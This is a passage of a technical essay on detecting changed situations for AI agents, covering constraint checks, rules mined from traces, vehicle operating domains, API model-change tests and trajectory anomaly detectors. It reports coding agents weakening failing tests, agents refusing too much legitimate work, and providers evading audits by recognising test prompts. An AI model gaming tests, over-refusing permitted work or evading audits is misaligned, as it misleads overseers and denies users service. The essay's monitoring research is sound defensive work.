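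Soundness means that every record the test flags is unsafe, and completeness means that it flags every unsafe record. Fariha and colleagues prove that a constraint with both properties always exists. But the constraint in their proof requires all the models that fit the data to agree on the new record, which is close to restating the definition. The proof offers no practical way to find the constraint.

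A second theorem covers relations of the form F = 0 that a program might actually discover. Breaking such a relation is enough to make a record unsafe under four conditions:

- F equals 0 on every training record.
- The relation is relevant to the type of model, meaning that a model altered with the help of F is still of that type.
- The training data contain at least two different outputs.
- At least one model of the permitted type fits the training data exactly.

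The proof starts with a model that fits and constructs another that behaves identically wherever F is 0 but differently on the new record. The theorem gives soundness but not completeness, because an unsafe record can satisfy every relation the program found. Real data are noisy, so the first and last conditions seldom hold exactly, though Fariha and colleagues argue that the reasoning carries over to approximate relations. The model can also be right on an unsafe record, since training may have produced the right model by luck.

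### How often each rule applies

An agent's rule applies when a case meets its conditions, and it binds when it changes what the agent would otherwise have done. A supervisor may also waive the rule. Each of these events has a usual frequency, which can change even while every individual request looks normal.

Suppose the shop handles 7,000 refund requests a week.

| Event | Usual week | This week |
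|---|---|---|
| An account hold blocks a payment | 35 | 0 |
| The $500 limit sends a claim to a supervisor | 140 | 150 |
| The refund window bars a claim | 350 | 360 |
| A supervisor waives the refund window | 14 | 72 |

A request from an account without a hold is ordinary, so no check on single requests would react to this week's lack of requests from held accounts. But a count of zero is very unlikely. If these requests arrive independently at their usual rate of five a day, the chance of seeing none for two days is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Perhaps the fraud team renamed the field that the agent reads, and the agent is now paying held accounts.

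Hospital software that warns doctors about risky orders and overdue tests can fail without anyone noticing. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking the drug amiodarone. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. Researchers there found their first faulty alert by chance, during a demonstration. They then reviewed how often 201 alerts had fired and found three more faults.

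Statistical methods can do this kind of review automatically. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises a comparison of six such methods, all of which found known malfunctions in four clinical systems. Finding known faults is easier than finding unknown ones, and it does not show how many false alarms the methods would raise.

The table also shows that supervisors waived the window for 20% of the claims it bars this week, up from the usual 4%. A courier strike that delayed thousands of parcels could explain the increase. The written rule would be unchanged, but precedents for refusing late claims would no longer match what supervisors decide. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and policies among the causes of faulty alerts and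 the resulting overrides. A new, more lenient supervisor could also produce the same numbers, so the increase is a reason to ask what changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise treats detecting a departure from normal behaviour and explaining a failure as separate tasks.

Rules can also coincide in ways they never have before, such as a held account, a claim above $500 and a waived window in the same request. The shop can check for this in a single request, but new combinations are more common than people expect. Ten yes-or-no rules allow 1,024 combinations, and most may never have occurred. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 56 combinations occurred once among 28,000 requests, the chance is 0.2%, and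 the shop should expect about 14 new combinations a week when nothing has changed. It could stop the agent for new combinations that include an account hold and only count the others.

### Rules mined from agents' traces

In programming, an invariant is a relation that should always hold. Several recent systems mine invariants or similar rules from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's runs.

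*TraceAegis* uses normal runs to learn the conditions under which an agent takes each action. Its clinic agent, for example, refers patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. If a later run sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist, the sequence of tool calls may be normal, but the usual link between symptom and department is broken. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the system caught 149 of 150 anomalies in which the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, compared with 120 for the same model without the learned rules.

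Removing the learned conditions lowered the system's F1 score from 0.948 to 0.892 across all anomalies in the clinic test. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. The published precision and accuracy imply that the full system flagged about 8% of normal runs, or about 3% with a different language model, DeepSeek-V3. At 1,000 normal runs a day, even the lower rate would produce about 30 mistaken flags daily.

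In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from rules written by experts. They argue that such rules gradually stop fitting because new models, tools and prompts move the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Their system takes traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe, for instance by approving or rejecting an action. When a rule blocks a safe trace or allows an unsafe one, the system looks for a property that distinguishes safe traces from unsafe ones and edits the rule accordingly. For example, it might add an exception for temporary files to a rule against destructive file commands.

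On 291 traces, the revised rules reached an F1 of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents that act in physical settings. False positives fell by up to 94%. The refund shop's waivers could provide the same kind of label. But the system builds its edits from a library of 16 to 24 properties per domain, so it cannot learn a distinction that none of those properties measures.

Dai and Wang (2026) learn from failures instead. In *AgentGuard*, they reduced 461 failed traces of coding agents to 15 rules, each with a condition, a forbidden action, any exceptions and a safer alternative. One rule tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task is to correct that test. On 100 new tasks, each run three times, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share completed successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Every task contained a planted problem,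 so these rates don't describe everyday work. The main remaining weakness was that the agent refused too much legitimate work.

Tools also have regularities. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses documentation and traces to infer a tool's contract, which states what must be true before a call and what the call changes. Agents that chose their tools using inferred contracts succeeded on 98.0% of tasks, compared with 99.0% for hand-written contracts, though the method still needs testing on real services. The experiment did not test change detection, but a broken contract could reveal a change, much as a broken transition rule can.

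### Regularities that hold by coincidence

Many relations in a set of records hold only because nothing has yet happened to break them. Software engineers have measured how common these are. Daikon, a widely used tool, proposes invariants from a fixed list of templates and keeps those that hold throughout a program's tests. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) compared Daikon with their own tool, Oca, which uses a language model to read the code and propose invariants.

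Reviewers examined 50 invariants from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged that 76% of Daikon's held only by coincidence, compared with 18% of Oca's. Oca's invariants also exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4. Checking candidate relations against data is evidently a weak way to filter out coincidences when the candidates are arbitrary, and it works better when something that understands the program proposes them.

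Coincidental invariants can also reduce accuracy. *SemLoc* (2026) compared ways of finding the faulty line in a program. Daikon supplied 78 invariants per program, and ranking lines by their violations put the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs. Language models supplied 3.4 constraints per program and reached 32.2%. That comparison favours the language models, which saw the failing tests while Daikon saw only the passing ones. But adding Daikon's invariants to GPT-OSS-120B's constraints lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 31.1%, because many of the extra violations were far from the fault.

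When a group has fewer records than numerical fields, some relations between the fields will always hold by coincidence. Suppose the shop learns separate constraints for gift cards and has 30 gift-card refunds with 40 numerical fields each. Thirty points in a 40-dimensional space always satisfy at least 11 independent linear relations exactly, whatever their values. The 31st refund will probably break some of these relations, and because they did not vary across the first 30 refunds, its score will be close to the maximum.

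The problem is worse for categories with no records. If constraints are learned separately for May, June and July, Fariha and colleagues' definition gives every August flight a score of 1. That score correctly reflects the lack of reference data for August, but an airline would not want to ground its planes because of it.

Comparing mined regularities with written rules can reduce these false alarms. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a system that extracts only explicit instructions from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. One such rule is that a refund must go to a payment method in the customer's profile. The shop could stop the agent when a broken regularity matches a written rule and send other broken regularities to a person for review. It should not discard them, because the relation that matters may be one that nobody wrote down.

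### Changes that break no constraint

Linear constraints cannot express some relations that have held without exception. Suppose every item costs $100, and half the refunds are for the full price and half for $50. The refund minus the price is then either 0 or −50, with a mean of −25 and a standard deviation of 25. A constraint that allows four standard deviations either side of the mean accepts values from −125 to 75. A $170 refund for a $100 item passes because the difference is only 70, although the shop has never refunded more than an item's price. Using the largest difference on record as the upper bound would catch this refund, but a single past mistake could raise that bound permanently.

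Regularities that involve multiplication are also hard to capture. If a refund equals price times quantity, no weighted sum of the three fields stays constant. Taking logarithms solves this case, because log(refund) − log(price) − log(quantity) is always 0, but a person has to choose that transformation. Fariha and colleagues suggest a nonlinear version of their method but tested only the linear one. Standard methods for mining rules about events over time handle only true-or-false facts, and *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) extends this mining to numbers and other types of data.

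A varied reference period can also hide a change. In the body-sensor data, running scored 0.71 against constraints learned from standing, but standing scored 0 against constraints learned from running. The running data varied so much that the standing data also fell within its usual ranges. Similarly, a shop that learned its constraints during a chaotic holiday season might detect nothing unusual for the rest of the year.

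Some new situations don't break any known relation. Even Oca's better invariants failed to expose 16 of the 25 bugs, although the test inputs were known to trigger them. For the refund agent, the shorter refund window in case C breaks no known relation if the records have no field for the policy.

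## Which facts about the environment should be tracked?

A detector can catch the shorter refund window in case C if each precedent includes the policy in force at the time. It can catch an account hold, a different currency or a new payment tool in the same way. The hard part is deciding in advance which facts to record. Makers of automated vehicles have had to do this, because regulators make them declare the conditions in which their vehicles can drive.

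### The declared domain of an automated vehicle

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. For a robotaxi, it might be city streets with a speed limit of up to 40 mph, by day or night, in anything short of heavy rain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves the manufacturer to set the conditions but lists some that the vehicle must recognise. These are rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, type of road and, where it applies, geographical area. (The Commission has since amended the regulation, and this list comes from the original text.)

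ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard for describing operational design domains, arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and sets a format for writing them down. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), a British guide to applying the standard, adds examples. The ISO standard does not cover how to monitor the conditions, so two manufacturers could describe the same domain identically but monitor it very differently. Other rules partly fill this gap. UN News (2026) reports that the first global regulation on automated driving, adopted in June, requires manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after deployment and vehicles to store safety-relevant data.

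*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes two steps for detecting when an automated truck that drives between depots has left the domain. The truck first classifies the current value of each parameter, such as whether snow is falling heavily, and then compares these values with the permitted ones. The comparison is simple, so most of the difficulty is in classifying the values correctly, and the paper suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall.

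Under the European regulation, a vehicle must also anticipate leaving its domain where it can. When it reaches a boundary of the domain, it has to come to a safe stop and warn any operator. It may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

A vehicle can be inside its declared domain and still be in conditions its software has rarely encountered. Dario and colleagues note that the boundaries declared for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to develop its machine-learning components. If a manufacturer declares that its car can drive at dusk but has trained it on few images of dusk, checking the time of day will not raise an alarm. Parameter checks therefore complement detectors for unfamiliar states.

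### Waymo and the flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the cars' approved scope of operation, excluding more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

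The filing does not establish whether flooded roads were already outside the declared domain. Either way, the car had correctly detected the deciding fact, but its software failed to stop the car in response.

The cars had trouble with flooding again a month later. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger describes getting stuck three times on one trip, including once after the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The April restrictions concerned faster roads and may not have covered all of these streets. But Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent its flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to the weather monitoring that the company used to prepare for flooding.

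Waymo had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused service there in November after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. A car that stops in traffic at the edge of its domain can create a new problem. Pausing is usually less disruptive for a refund agent, because the customer waits a while and a supervisor at the shop spends a few minutes on the case.

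### What to store with each precedent

The European Commission also specifies what a vehicle must log whenever it starts an emergency manoeuvre, asks a remote operator for help or brings itself to a safe stop. The log has to give the reason where appropriate, the date, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. A precedent needs similar context, plus facts about the business. For the refund agent, a reasonable starting list would be:

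| Parameter | Headphones precedent | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 7 (30-day window) | 7 | 8 (10-day window) |
| Agent's permissions | Refunds up to $500 | Same | Same |
| Payment tool's interface | Version 3 | Same | Same |
| Language model | June release | Same | Same |
| Currency and unit | US dollars, whole dollars | Same | Same |
| Jurisdiction | California | Same | Same |
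| Time since the order | 12 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| Counterparty | The buyer, on the original card | Same | Same |
| Active holds | None | Fraud hold | None |

Both new requests repeat the precedent's wording, but each differs from it in one row of the table. Ordinary code can find that difference without a model or a similarity threshold. In case B, the agent must not pay. In case C, the agent can check the order's age against the new window. The order is 12 days old and the window is 10 days, so the precedent no longer supports approval.

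Each parameter needs its own rule for comparison. Currencies and holds should match exactly. Permissions have an order, so a precedent set under a $500 limit still works if the limit rises to $800, but may not if it falls to $100. Requiring dates to match would reject every precedent, so the agent should compare the order's age with the window instead. A blank field should count as unknown.

The record should have a separate field for the unit. If the payment tool used to take whole dollars and now takes cents, an agent that copies the number 180 from the precedent will refund $1.80 instead of $180.

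### Familiar values in a new combination

Checking each parameter separately can miss a new situation. Suppose a shop has refunded euros through its old payment tool and dollars through its new one. The first euro refund through the new tool passes both checks because the currency and the tool are each familiar. But the shop has no record of the two together, and the new tool may round euros differently or send them to a different bank.

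Automated driving has the same problem. A vehicle might handle heavy rain at 20 mph and dry roads at 60 mph, but not heavy rain at 60 mph. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, asks for wording that recognises dependencies between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves in its proposal for guidance on the UN rules, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

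Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations the records contain. For groups of t parameters, it is

coverage = t-way value combinations on record / t-way value combinations that can occur

Ten yes/no parameters have 20 individual values, 180 pairwise combinations of values (45 pairs of parameters with four combinations each), and 1,024 full combinations.

Two records, one with "yes" for every fact and one with "no", cover every individual value. Once both are recorded, a check on individual values would never flag a new situation, even though the two records contain only half of the 180 pairwise combinations of values.

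Covering all the pairs takes few records. *FairSense* (2025), which uses this method to choose simulation settings, gives 12 configurations as enough for ten yes/no parameters, but six can be enough. In the first record, every parameter is "no". Each parameter is then "yes" in a different set of three of the other five records. There are exactly ten ways to choose three records out of five, so each parameter gets its own set.

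Every pair of parameters then appears in all four combinations. Both are "no" in the first record. Both are "yes" in at least one record, because two groups of three records chosen from five must overlap. Each is also "yes" in some record where the other is "no", because the two groups differ.

Pairwise coverage is now 100%, but the store contains only 6 of the 1,024 full combinations, or 0.6%. Each record contains 120 three-way combinations, so the six contain at most 720 of the 960 possible. High pairwise coverage can therefore make an agent's experience look broader than it is.

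The denominator should leave out combinations that cannot occur. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints rule out two of 36 combinations, and nine of the remaining 34 cover every valid pair. If the shop never refunds gift cards to a bank account, that pair's absence from its records is not a gap.

To judge a single request, a detector can look for the smallest group of values that have never occurred together. A new value is a group of one, and the euro refund through the new tool is a group of two. Software testers often check only small groups because, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains, the method assumes that most failures come from interactions between a few factors. Checking only small groups works less well for rules with many conditions. If the shop's special refund rule applies only to business customers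 in Germany during a courier strike, every pair of those facts may have occurred before, even if all three never have together.

A new pair of values, like a new combination of rules, may just be rare. Suppose one account in 200 has a hold and one request in 100 comes from Canada, independently of each other, so the two should coincide once in 20,000 requests. After 28,000 requests, the chance that the shop has never seen them together is e⁻¹·⁴, or about 25%. The first such request is worth checking because no precedent covers it, but it is not evidence that anything has changed.

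### When a provider changes a model without notice

The parameter record is only as accurate as its version numbers. A provider can change a language model without changing its name, so the "language model" row can still match after the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes to expect, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision. Customers who use the model through an API, the interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, can't see these changes and can only compare outputs.

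Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin called this problem model equality testing in 2024. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. With this test, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models had a different output distribution from the weights Meta had released.

Their test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

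MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the API, and k measures how alike two answers are. E is the average over many pairs. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as alike as answers from the same source, and the result is 0.

Suppose the shop regularly sends its model a borderline refund request and records only whether the answer is "approve" or "refer". If k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to 2(p − q)², where p and q are the approval rates in the reference sample and today's sample. If the model approved 60 of 100 requests in the reference sample and 80 of 100 today, the statistic is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the shop can shuffle the 200 answers between the two samples many times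 and recalculate the statistic each time. If nothing had changed, a gap of 20 points or more would appear in roughly one comparison in 500.

A request that the model approves every time is a poor test prompt, because it will probably still be approved 100 times out of 100 after most changes to the model. Customers cannot influence fixed prompts, so if the agent's approval rate rises in live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, the requests have probably changed rather than the model.

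Detecting a small change takes a far larger sample than detecting a big one. To catch a rise from 60% to 80% four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop needs about 80 answers in each sample. To catch a rise from 60% to 62%, it needs about 9,300. Cost is therefore a central concern in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which defines a good test as one that gives few false alarms and misses few changes while using few paid requests.

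Running the reference model locally can reduce the cost. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API, which charges for every answer, with a copy of the model that the tester fully controls. In a rank test, the tester might draw 99 local answers to a prompt, add one from the API, score all 100 and note the API answer's rank. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a build-up of ranks at one end over many prompts reveals a difference. Running a local copy requires the model's weights, so a shop that uses a closed model has to rely on answers it collected earlier from the same API.

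A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the substitute approves the borderline request 80% of the time, but the provider uses it for only half the traffic. The shop sees about 70 approvals out of 100. MMD² falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. A provider could also recognise test prompts and answer them with the genuine model, so the rank-based method is designed to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

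Honest updates can dilute the evidence in the same way if they arrive while the shop is collecting its sample. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of two collections of text to determine whether one model wrote both. To study updates that arrive during collection, it replaces a growing share of one model's texts with another's. The shop can reduce this problem by collecting each sample quickly. If it repeats the test every day, it also needs to control false alarms across the whole series of tests.

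Tools are easier to check. The agent can store a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's interface description, and recalculate it before each call to see whether the description has changed. Any edit changes the hash, even a corrected typo. But the hash stays the same if the tool's behavior changes and its description doesn't, for example if a payment tool starts queuing refunds it used to pay at once. A scheduled test refund in the provider's test environment would detect that change, as long as the test environment received the same update.

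When the agent's behaviour changes, a dated record of these parameters helps the shop find the cause. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends linking such changes to specific updates of the agent's configuration or model, or to shifts in its inputs. Without the record, the shop would have to work out from memory and release notes when each parameter changed.

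### Readings that are late or wrong

A parameter check depends on accurate readings, and the condition it is meant to detect can interfere with them. Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, relies on cameras alone and includes a system that should detect when their view is too poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated detector might have affected three of the nine incidents.

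NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and its later request for information describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common driving conditions. These crashes show the risk of judging visibility from the cameras alone, though they are not examples of a driverless car leaving its declared domain, because the software is meant for a supervising driver. A refund agent has the same weakness if it decides whether its copy of the account record is current by reading only that copy.

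Readings also go out of date between the check and the action. Suppose the agent checks at 10:00, finds no hold, and sees that every recorded value matches the precedent. The fraud team adds a hold at 10:02, and the agent pays at 10:05. The agent should read the hold again just before it pays. The payment service could do better by checking for a hold as part of the payment itself, which leaves no gap between the check and the payment.

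Some facts stay valid much longer than others, so each reading needs a timestamp and its own maximum age. The shop might accept a jurisdiction from last month's records but require a hold status from the last few seconds.

### Gaps in the list

The European list of driving conditions includes rain but does not name standing water. The two usually occur together, but water can stay on a road after the rain stops, and a burst pipe can flood a street on a dry day, when a control based on weather forecasts would not react. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a broken water main, and the company did not answer.

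The refund agent depends on similar stand-ins. If it treats "original card" as proof that the buyer will receive the money, it has no field to show that the buyer has since cancelled the card. To find such gaps, someone can compare the recorded circumstances of each wrong refund with those of the precedent the agent followed. If every field matches, the record lacks the fact that mattered, and the shop should add it. This method finds a missing fact only after the agent has made at least one mistake.

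### Changes that do not matter

A long list also creates false alarms. Suppose the policy version, permissions, tool interface and language model each change about once a month, independently and at random times. If the agent requires an exact match on all four, a month-old precedent has about a 2% chance (e⁻⁴) of still being usable. Nearly all the shop's precedents would become unusable within weeks, mostly because of changes that don't affect refunds for damaged headphones.

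The agent can avoid this by recording which parts of a parameter the decision relied on. If the headphones precedent cites the clause on damaged goods, it stays valid when a new policy version changes only the price of gift wrapping. Case C changes the cited clause, so the agent has to reconsider. A new language model is a reason to test the agent again, but it need not invalidate a precedent that a supervisor confirmed, because the shop's decision did not depend on which model proposed it.

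Under the draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* for the UN driving rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a manufacturer might not have to change the declared domain to operate in a new area if the area falls within the existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The draft addresses areas with different traffic laws or behaviour separately. Similarly, the refund agent could use the headphones precedent for a customer in Nevada once someone has checked that Nevada and California treat refunds for damaged goods alike.

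## Does the sequence of an agent's actions reveal a changed situation?

A list of parameters covers only the facts someone thought to record, but the agent's behaviour might reveal a change outside that list. If the payment tool starts rejecting a call that used to work, the refund agent may try again, look up the order a second time or ask the customer for details it never needed before. Each step is ordinary by itself, but the sequence is unusual. A detector could learn the usual sequences from past runs and flag a departure without knowing its cause.

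### What an average hides

Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps is a simple way to summarise the run, but it can hide a single odd step. Suppose nine steps of a ten-step run have the embedding (1, 0) and the odd one has (0, 1), so its cosine similarity to the others is 0. The average of all ten is (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity to the average of an ordinary run, (1, 0), is 0.9/√0.82, or about 0.994, so the two runs look almost identical by this measure.

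Averaging also discards order, so a run that checks for an account hold and then pays has the same average as one that pays and then checks.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested how much this matters. The normal runs came from two collections, one with steps in plain language and one with structured tool calls. GPT-5 made faulty versions by adding one to three invalid steps, such as searching for new apps while handling a request from a phone company's customer. The main test had 1,000 normal runs and 836 faulty ones.

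Advani reports the results as F1, calculated from precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of faulty runs caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best standard outlier detector on averaged embeddings had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.57, for an F1 of 0.69. Flagging every run in this test would have given a precision of 836/1,836, or 0.46, and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.63. Two other standard detectors had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53, worse than flagging every run.

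### Matching the plan to the task

Advani then fine-tuned an encoder to place each task close to the plans that suit it, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The final system, Trajectory Guard, adds a recurrent network, which reads the steps one at a time and condenses the run into 128 numbers. Another network condenses the task into 128 numbers. Training uses only normal runs and minimises a loss with two parts:

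L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

The matching part compares a task with its own run and with a run for a different task:

L_match = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)

Here d is the distance between two lists of 128 numbers. The loss is 0 only when the task is closer to its own run than to the other run by at least 1. If a refund request is 0.4 from its own run and 0.9 from a password reset run, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the request towards its own run and away from the password reset.

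The rebuilding part is the squared error between the original steps and the network's reconstruction of them from the 128 numbers. After training, this error should be low for normal runs and high for runs with strange steps.

F1 rose to 0.92 with both parts. On a separate validation set, it was 0.82 with matching alone and 0.75 with rebuilding alone. The matching-only version also reads the steps in order, so the gain seems to come from learning to rebuild normal runs, not just from using their order.

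The planted faults may make this test easier than real use. Adding steps makes a run longer, and the comparison includes no detector that uses only length. Advani also chose the alarm threshold using faults that GPT-5 had written in the same way. Because the faults are mostly extra steps, the test provides little evidence about runs with the right steps in the wrong order.

Advani also tested the system on faults from outside sources. It caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. But neither set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

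*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, with 605 normal sessions from RAS-Eval alongside 3,797 attacked ones. Detectors given only the tool names, the length of each response and a crude code for the arguments reached an AUROC of about 0.64. Detectors given embeddings of the arguments and responses reached at least 0.89. The attacks mostly change the content of the calls rather than their pattern, much as case A changes only the amount.

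Zavrak's best detectors scored 0.975 using a pooled summary of the embeddings that ignored their order. Pooling can therefore work when the detector is trained on labelled attacks. But the high score may be partly due to the data, because the normal sessions came from eight language models while all the attacks targeted one. A detector could do fairly well by recognising that model's typical behaviour.

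The same study shows that such tests can easily mislead. When the training and test sets shared tasks, the AUROC of the detector without content rose from 0.640 to 0.898 because the detector could learn which tools went with which task.

Trajectory Guard's clearest advantage is speed. It checks a run in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the language-model judges it was compared with took 557 to 892 milliseconds. The most accurate judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95, higher than Trajectory Guard's. For a refund that already takes several seconds, the better accuracy may be worth an extra half second.

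The network performs worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps but 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. The 128 numbers cannot hold all the detail of a long run, so the network recreates even a valid one badly and raises a false alarm.

### Learning from labelled faults

Trajectory Guard learns what normal runs look like. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on labelled examples of faults. The detector also identifies the step where a run went wrong, so the agent can return to the step before it instead of starting again. That works when the agent is writing a draft or running a search, but a refund agent can't always take back a payment.

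To build the training data, Liu and colleagues took successful runs from 13 tasks in five areas, including coding, web browsing and simulated household work. They changed one step in each run, so they knew where the fault was, and had a language model continue from there. The dataset contains 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty. People who reviewed 500 of them agreed with the recorded type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

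The faults fall into three types:

| Fault | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Inefficiency | The agent looks up the same order three times |
| Unwarranted continuation | The customer withdraws the claim, and the agent pays anyway |

Unwarranted continuation is the closest to acting on an outdated precedent, because the agent carries on after the task has become impossible or unnecessary. To create it, Liu and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed, set conflicting requirements, or inserted a message that the task was complete and had the agent ignore it. With all three methods, the run contains evidence of the change. In Case C, the run would contain no such evidence if the agent never looked up the new policy.

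Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on this data. Fine-tuning raised its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for normal runs and the F1 for faulty ones, from 70.4% to 81.8%. Its accuracy at locating faults rose much more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. To be counted as correct in locating a fault, the model had to give the right step number and a description that roughly matched the fault. The team required the description because models could reach about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

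The main test used new runs of tasks that also appeared in training, and Zavrak's results suggest this overlap can inflate scores. A stricter experiment left all household tasks out of the training data. Macro-F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% with household examples included. The score for locating the fault fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%.

So a detector can learn something general about faulty runs, at least when the same process creates the faults in each area. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models fail at this task, but the models they compared without training them for it had at most eight billion parameters. The results don't show how today's far more capable models would do. Because the headline scores combine the three types of fault, they also don't show how well the detector recognises unwarranted continuation.

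### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

Both detectors judge whether a run looks wrong so far. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate how likely it is to end badly. Their monitor, ProbGuard, works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no statements about the situation, called predicates, and marks the combinations that are unsafe.
2. The monitor converts every moment of past runs into a combination of answers, which it treats as a state.
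3. It counts how often each state led to each other state and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. During a new run, it calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

Suppose the refund agent has called the payment tool and is waiting for a reply. The shop chooses two predicates, whether the tool has confirmed a payment and whether it has paid twice. Three combinations can occur: "waiting" (no, no), "paid once" (yes, no) and "paid twice" (yes, yes). The agent closes the case after any confirmation, so only "waiting" can lead to another combination.

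| From "waiting" to | Times in 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once | 70 | 0.70 |
| Waiting | 28 | 0.28 |
| Paid twice (unsafe) | 2 | 0.02 |

Let x be the chance that a waiting case ends in a double payment. This can happen at the next step, with probability 0.02, or the agent can still be waiting, with probability 0.28, and face the same risk again. So

x = 0.02 + 0.28x

which gives x = 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8%. The chance of staying safe is 97.2%, so a monitor with a threshold of 90% lets the agent continue.

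A transition that is possible but missing from the records would get a probability of zero. To prevent this, ProbGuard can add 1 to the count of every possible transition. The counts here become 71, 29 and 3, and the estimated risk rises to 3/74, or about 4.1%.

Now suppose an update makes the payment tool queue its refunds. The agent often calls the tool again while a refund is queued, so the true probabilities from "waiting" become 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The real risk of a double payment is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. ProbGuard still calculates 2.8%, because the state is still called "waiting" and its counts are not updated during operation. To detect the change, the shop would have to compare recent transition counts with the old ones, which is a simple form of the transition models used to detect changed dynamics.

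The model also assumes that only the current state matters. If the agent usually calls again after its fifth check, a case on its fifth check is riskier than a new one, yet the model counts both as "waiting". The shop could add a predicate for the number of checks, but each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer records for each state.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, on software that does not use a language model. They used seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and safe runs from six other scenarios.

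| Required chance of staying safe | Warning time before the violation | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

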